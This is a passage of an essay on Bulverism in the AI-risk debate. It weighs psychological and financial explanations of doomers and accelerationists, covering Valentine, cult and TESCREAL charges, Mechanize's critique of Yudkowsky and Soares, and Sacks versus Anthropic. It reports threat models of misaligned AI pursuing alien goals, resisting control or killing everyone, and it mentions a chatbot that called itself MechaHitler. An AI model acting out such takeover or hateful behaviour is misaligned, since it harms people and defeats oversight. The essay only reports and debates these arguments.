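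Valentine had made a harsher version of the argument in late 2022, in a post called "Here's the Exit". He described the fear of AI as an addictive game that people play to distract themselves from an inner pain, and he told readers who felt stressed about the end of the world that they were hallucinating. He insisted that he wasn't denying the risk. Several readers answered that they felt nothing like the fear he described and still thought AI would probably wipe out humanity. Others recognized themselves in the post, including one who said the advice would once have been tremendously good for him and that he still thought AI might kill everyone.

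That reader took the advice and kept the belief, and the two are consistent. If someone's heart pounds whenever she reads about AI, and nothing she does in the next few minutes will change the outcome, she would be better off calmer whether the danger is large or small. A friend can tell her so without refuting anything. Valentine's worry that two decades of frightening people has led to burnout is similar advice. Telling her "You are hallucinating" is different because it is a claim about how accurately she sees the world.

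"Chill out" can mean either "feel calmer" or "work less on AI risk". How much work AI risk deserves depends on how dangerous AI is, so anyone who recommends doing less needs an argument about the danger itself.

Other critics find doomers too calm. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI will end normal life for his readers within a year, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who sees a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. Wennerberg says he would go mad if he believed such things. He declines to judge the forecasts and accepts that the researchers are sincere, but suspects that they take pleasure in the apocalypse without acknowledging it.

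On its own, this is a guess about why they talk as they do, and it could be true whatever AI does. But Wennerberg also uses it to explain a policy. The *AI 2027* forecasters would rather see superintelligence built slowly and carefully than never built, because they think a permanent ban is unrealistic. Wennerberg suggests that a world without it would disappoint them. To avoid Bulverism, he would first have to show that a ban is realistic. And if terror and composure both count as symptoms, nothing a believer does could count against the diagnosis.

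### Cults and religions

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that AI doomism was becoming "indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion". Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted him in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, which ends by comparing doomers to doomsday cultists who never question their own predictions. The comparison is still popular. In 2026 The Korea Daily asked in the headline of *AI Doomsday* whether the threat is a modern religious myth.

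Used as bare insults, these labels are Bulverism because they offer a psychological explanation in place of a refutation. Weiss-Blatt does make a substantive complaint, that doomers offer no evidence, which readers can check against what doomers have published. But her criteria for being a doomer include making up fake scenarios and having no evidence for them, so her definition excludes anyone with a good argument. Her claim about cultists is also easier to test now than in 2023, because Lifland and Kokotajlo have publicly graded their own scenario and reported that events were running behind it.

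Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, gave the best defense of judging strange ideas by appearances in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He imagines people in robes and beads who live in a remote compound and have arguments you can't refute. You would conclude from experience that they are a cult, and he thinks you should trust that conclusion. This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to join them, since clever people can produce bad arguments faster than a visitor can find the flaws.

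Looking like a cult is evidence of error only if groups that are wrong look like cults more often than groups that are right. It stops being much use as evidence once people outside the group start making the same argument, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did not come to AI through LessWrong. An outsider can reasonably be suspicious until he has time to look at the arguments, but his suspicion doesn't refute them.

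A more precise version of the cult charge is that members of a close community influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If ten researchers say the risk is high but eight of them are deferring to the other two, their ten opinions should count as two. Someone who hears only the famous forecasts will also misjudge what forecasters think, because very short timelines get more coverage than longer ones, as Habryka agreed in the 2025 thread. Neither point is Bulverism, because each corrects a count of opinions without dismissing anyone's arguments. The same correction applies to skeptics who all work in one laboratory.

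### The record of failed prophets

After a former Anthropic employee warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, the Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (September 2026) compared his warning with older ones. In 1970 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the next ten years. In 1977 President Carter warned that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. Neither happened, so the editors see no reason to worry about AI.

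Despite its title, the editorial contains a real argument. It gives an inductive reason to think the warning is false, which doesn't depend on the psychology of the person giving it. A reply has to address how strongly the record supports that conclusion.

*Memetic Judo #1*, a post by an activist who is worried about AI, calls the argument legitimate but weak. One reason is survivorship bias, since anyone alive to look back will find that every prophecy of human extinction has failed, however great the danger was. This reply doesn't excuse Ehrlich's failed predictions, because many people would have survived the famines he predicted.

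The post also includes Will Petillo's list of warnings that many relevant experts supported. He counts overpopulation as a false alarm, but thinks the hole in the ozone layer was a real threat that countries averted by acting on the warning. He also lists climate change and nuclear war, which are harder to judge. Petillo compiled the list from memory and calls it informal, so it can't establish a success rate, but it does show that the rate depends on which prophets we count. Ozone chemists and religious visionaries have very different records, and we need to know something about the case for AI risk to decide which group its proponents belong with.

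Even a crude count of failed prophecies leaves some risk that the next one is right. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has never happened in *n* trials as 1/(*n* + 2), so after 50 failed prophecies, the next would have about a 2% chance of coming true. The rule treats all prophecies as equally credible, which they aren't, but it shows that a long run of failures is much better evidence that the next prophecy will probably fail than that it can be safely ignored. The same record also counts against near-certainty of doom, unless there is strong evidence that this case is different.

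Skeptics can argue from the track record of new machines as well as from that of doomsday predictions. A commenter on the post argued that new machines usually break, especially prototypes, whereas an AI takeover would require an untested system to beat humanity without a fatal bug. This argument addresses the risk itself, and its strength doesn't depend on past predictions of the end of the world.

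### TESCREAL and intellectual ancestry

Some critics trace ideas about AI to particular movements. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven of these under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope people will use technology to transcend human limits, or give great weight to the far future.

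Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, draws on the idea to describe a "cult of AI" among billionaires who want to build superhuman AI as fast as possible. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, applies it to people who warn about such AI, and argues that tech industrialists' talk of a rogue AI apocalypse conceals reactionary aims. Critics use the same ancestry to explain both the rush to build AI and the fear of it, so it can't show which of the two is mistaken. At most it could explain why both groups expect AI to surpass us soon, and a critic would still have to show that this expectation is wrong.

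Maréchal reports that some of her peers in civil society find the acronym off-putting, and she is happy to use other terms. A different name wouldn't fix the argument, because a forecast can come from a disreputable movement and still be right.

The ancestry of a belief is more relevant when the question is what people want. Maréchal calls the beliefs "bonkers" and says she used to think debating such "kooks" was a waste of time, but changed her mind because they now hold power. If an executive hopes that digital beings will replace humanity, the public has good reason to know that before trusting him to decide what to build, just as it would want to know what shares a judge owns. That hope would be a reason not to let him decide even if all his predictions about AI were correct.

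## Is it Bulverism to say that AI companies and accelerationists are after money?

Critics also attribute motives to people who want AI built faster, usually greed. The best-known version of this charge comes from the American novelist Upton Sinclair, who wrote in the 1930s that it is difficult to get a man to understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it. The line explains a failure to understand, so anyone who uses it against an opponent has already assumed that the opponent is missing something. It would apply equally well to a safety researcher whose grant depends on the danger being real.

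The technology investor Marc Andreessen published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. The futurist Gerd Leonhard replied on his website, Futurist Gerd, in *Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"*, and the rest of his title calls the essay "A Reductionist, Self-Serving Ode to Singularity". Leonhard also finds the essay grossly misleading and sets out to quote from it, so he isn't relying on the charge of self-interest alone. But his title poisons the well, because readers see that charge before they read about any mistake in the essay.

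### A company that wants to automate all work

The start-up Mechanize is a harder case. Its stated long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work in the economy, so its founders would lose a great deal if governments slowed AI down. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), published on the company's website, criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods would have alien preferences and, once powerful enough, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

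The three founders mainly complain about a lack of evidence. The chapter on why AI's preferences will be alien includes a fictional dialogue of about 800 words and more than 1,400 words of stories about an invented company, but effectively no experiments. An online appendix does list real misbehavior, such as a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that these vices are distinctly human, since Hitler was a person. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares discount an AI's good behavior because many different goals could produce it. Many goals could also lead a coworker to bring homemade cookies to the office, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence.

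They then attack the book's main analogy, which compares training an AI to natural selection. Selection gave humans a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that selection can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent, which trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison. For example, a child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably agree.

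Finally, they deny that engineers will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. They expect a stage when AIs, much like Microsoft today, can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world. They think people will be able to find and fix problems during that stage.

None of these arguments depends on who owns Mechanize. Anyone can count the experiments in the chapter. After a reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter answered the point about gradient descent without mentioning money. The commenter agreed that training adjusts every parameter, but wrote that it does so through a simple scoring formula and a simple update rule that would easily fit into DNA, so developers don't have fine-grained control. Another commenter argued that some dangerous behavior may not appear until AIs are very capable, in which case its absence now shows little.

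The founders' financial stake matters more when readers have to take their word for a claim. For example, they write that models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. A reader who doesn't follow the research can't easily tell what the founders have left out, and the founders have a financial reason to leave things out. Their stake would matter most if they asked to decide for everyone else how fast to automate the economy.

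One reader on the forum called the arguments reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith, because the company's business model is to speed AI up. This is circumstantial ad hominem rather than Bulverism. The reader thought the arguments seemed good but hesitated to accept them because of who was making them, whereas a Bulverist would have assumed that the essay was wrong and used the company's motives to explain the error.

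A long argument about pay followed. A commenter said that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and asked why only one side's income should count. Another replied that AI companies pay comparable salaries, but that Barnett will probably be a billionaire if Mechanize succeeds. Barnett answered that he had criticized arguments for AI risk in hundreds of posts, comments and conversations from 2023 onward, before he planned to start a company.

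Yudkowsky mentioned a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, which he understood was partly meant to leave him free to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. The first time was in 2001, when he told its main funder, who was paying for rapid progress in AI, that making AI safe might also take work.

These histories are good evidence that neither man came to his view because of money. They can't show whether money now makes it harder for Barnett to change his mind. The gift would reduce that pressure on Yudkowsky, but his reputation would still give him a reason to keep his view. One participant regretted that only one comment so far had addressed the substance of the essay, which is the problem Arbital's rule against unlabeled psychologizing was meant to prevent.

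Barnett and colleagues also psychologize a little. One of their headings accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using unfalsifiable theories "to mask their lack of evidence". The word "mask" is a guess about motive, since it suggests that the two know they lack evidence. Barnett and colleagues also compare the book to theology, by which they mean its method of using allegories to support untestable claims about ultrapowerful beings. They wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, because flat-Earthers at least start from observations. They add that it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders. The comparison satisfies Lewis's rule about order because it comes after four sections of argument.

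### The bitter pill

Yudkowsky and Soares have their own explanation of why people disagree with them. In chapter 5 they argue that a future full of flourishing people would not be the most efficient way for an AI to fulfill "strange alien purposes". They say they could end the chapter there, but that in their experience "this bitter pill is often hard for people to swallow".

In October 2025 a reader objected to this passage in a LessWrong thread called *Is there not legitimate disagreement about this premise of IABI,ED?* The reader thought the passage treated disagreement as emotional avoidance and left no room for anyone who had understood the argument and rejected it. The reader suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares should have called the point an assumption and asked people to judge the rest of the book on that basis. A defender replied that no rule forbids mentioning that someone may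 be biased, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had gone on to give more detailed arguments. The defender also doubted that the remark was an accusation, and thought it was there to let readers know that the most important step was over.

The order of the chapter supports the defender. Yudkowsky and Soares give their argument before they mention the pill, and then they take up objections, which a Bulverist would not have done. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, lists several objections that they answer in print, such as that AIs might want humans as trading partners or might leave us alone because the universe is big.

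But putting an argument first doesn't guarantee that it works. Another commenter noted that the argument about efficiency is close to a tautology if the AI's purposes are strange enough. It is less clear whether some of those purposes could be compatible with human flourishing. A further commenter said that skeptics don't accept that an AI trained on human writing will be alien. The remark about the pill is fair to someone who grants the premises and balks at the conclusion, but not to someone who rejects a premise, since that objection still needs an answer.

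"Hopes and copes", their name for the ways people think superintelligence might still turn out well, is harder to defend. In internet slang, a cope is a belief that somebody adopts to avoid facing something painful. The website responds to a long list of these ideas, but it labels them all this way before responding, whatever reasons people had for raising them. Arbital's rule would require the responses to come first.

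### Baptists and bootleggers

In his 2023 essay, Andreessen accused the people who warn about AI of serving somebody's financial interests. He borrowed an idea from Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers supported because they sold alcohol illegally. As SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, Andreessen calls the true believers in an AI "moral panic" Baptists and those who take advantage of it bootleggers.

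He argues in the essay, which he posted on the website of his investment firm a16z, that bootleggers use Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are sincere and even when they are right. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking reform. He says that Congress sold it to the public as a restraint on big banks, but that the banks co-opted it and are now much larger.

Andreessen then concedes that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and turns to whether AI will kill everyone. Lewis would have wanted him to address that question before discussing motives. Point Nine, another venture capital firm, complains in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* that Andreessen psychoanalyzes worried people instead of addressing the issue. According to Point Nine, his only argument on the issue itself is that AI isn't alive, so it has no goals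 and doesn't want to kill you. That is at least an argument about AI rather than about motives, and so is the obvious reply that a chess program can capture your queen without being alive.

Point Nine's reply also counts against the simplest form of the profit charge. Venture capitalists generally stand to gain from an AI boom, but those at Point Nine told Andreessen he was wrong about the danger.

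### Insincere, false or self-serving?

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his hopes and fears for AI. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) quotes him as "deeply afraid" of where AI is heading. 404 Media reported that Clark also described AI as a mysterious creature that people must acknowledge as real before they can tame it.

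David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, adds that Sacks blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

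Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

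Sacks's accusation suggests that Clark doesn't mean what he says, that AI is less dangerous than he says, and that the rules Anthropic wants would benefit Anthropic. Any one of these could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The warning is insincere. | Private messages that contradict it, or a habit of dropping it whenever it becomes costly |
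| The warning is false. | Facts about what AI systems can do and how well people can control them |
| The proposed rule would benefit its proposer. | The text of the rule, and an estimate of what it would cost the company and its competitors |

A memo telling Anthropic's staff to exaggerate the danger to hurt start-ups would be strong evidence of insincerity, but AI might still be dangerous. The claim about rules is the easiest to check. California's SB 53, an AI transparency law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That makes it an unlikely way to hurt start-ups, though Anthropic might gain from some other rule. A rule can also be good even if it benefits the people who propose it. A law requiring seat belts saves lives even though the companies that make them profit from it.

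An opponent could question Sacks's motives in the same way. He is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists make their money from start-ups. The opponent could say that he attacks regulation only to protect his investments, but that wouldn't show that the regulation is any good.

### Doom trolling

The computer scientist Cal Newport complained in June 2026 that AI companies keep frightening the public about their own products, a habit he calls doom trolling. In *Dear AI Companies*, he asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick report that warns its F-150 trucks may soon burst into flames and says Ford can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same with a report on AI that might improve itself beyond human control. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, the only moral course is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else,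 and that if they don't, they are terrifying millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

The dilemma is about whether the companies are sincere and behaving well, so it doesn't show that AI is safe. If Ford published such a report and kept selling the trucks, its customers would have good reason to call it hypocritical, but they would be foolish to conclude that the trucks were fireproof.

Continuing to build AI also doesn't prove that a company is lying about the danger. One of Newport's readers pointed out that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their products posed grave risks, and sold them anyway. Another reader answered that those companies hid the danger, while AI companies advertise it. An executive may also believe that if his company stops, a more reckless one will build the technology first. Newport rejects that excuse, perhaps rightly, but an executive could still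 sincerely believe it.

Newport does make one claim about the danger itself, which is that it is possible to build very useful AI products without moving toward catastrophe. The claim rests on his authority as a computer scientist, and other computer scientists disagree. Even if it is true, the companies could still be building something more dangerous than they need to.

In PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), Newport said there were many possible explanations for what the companies gain from frightening talk, and that he didn't know which mattered most. He said such talk makes the technology seem important, attracts engineers who already think this way, and might lead to rules that hold back competitors. But he thought the biggest reason was that people in Silicon Valley simply talk like this, and that for many of them the belief is almost religious. If so, many of the people giving these warnings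 believe them, and Newport's charge of cynicism is mostly wrong.

### Does marketing explain the warnings?

The idea that AI companies invented these warnings to sell their products doesn't fit the dates. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI keeps improving itself, to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. By 2008, Steve Omohundro was writing about why AIs with very different goals would all try to preserve themselves, and Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In a blog post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that Yudkowsky has been warning people "for decades".

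Companies could still repeat an old warning because it has become good for business. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction brings in investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting boom made people worry. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, so a skeptic may want to check their reasoning rather than take their word for it. Someone may also still find evidence for the claim.

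Marketing is an even worse explanation of warnings from people with nothing to sell. Technology executives signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but so did many academics and members of civil society. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year and said he did so to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. His resignation is evidence that he means what he says, though not that he is right.

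*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes sympathetic remarks from former national security officials. One of them, Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI is on course to cause human extinction but wants precautions anyway. These remarks are endorsements for a book, so they don't show what such officials usually think, but they are hard to explain as attempts to increase an AI company's sales.

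For the companies, money can be a reason to alarm people or to reassure them. Newport told PBS that through the fall and winter the industry kept saying white-collar jobs were about to disappear. Then, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about going public, the message changed. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was glad to have been wrong about jobs, and Amodei said he had meant that AI would automate parts of jobs.

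A critic could say that the companies predicted mass unemployment to make AI look powerful, and then played down the threat to calm investors. Either explanation might be right. But if wanting money makes a company as likely to raise the alarm as to reassure people, that motive doesn't explain why it did one rather than the other.

The explanation would be more useful if it predicted which message a company would give and when. The talks with bankers look like a start, since they might explain the reassurance about jobs. But Newport says the companies then strongly emphasized warnings about superintelligence and AI that improves itself, which seems unlikely to calm investors. He called their messaging erratic and doubted there was a grand plan behind it. Someone who still suspects a plan could write down which message each company will favor before its next sale of shares, then compare that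 prediction with what the company says.
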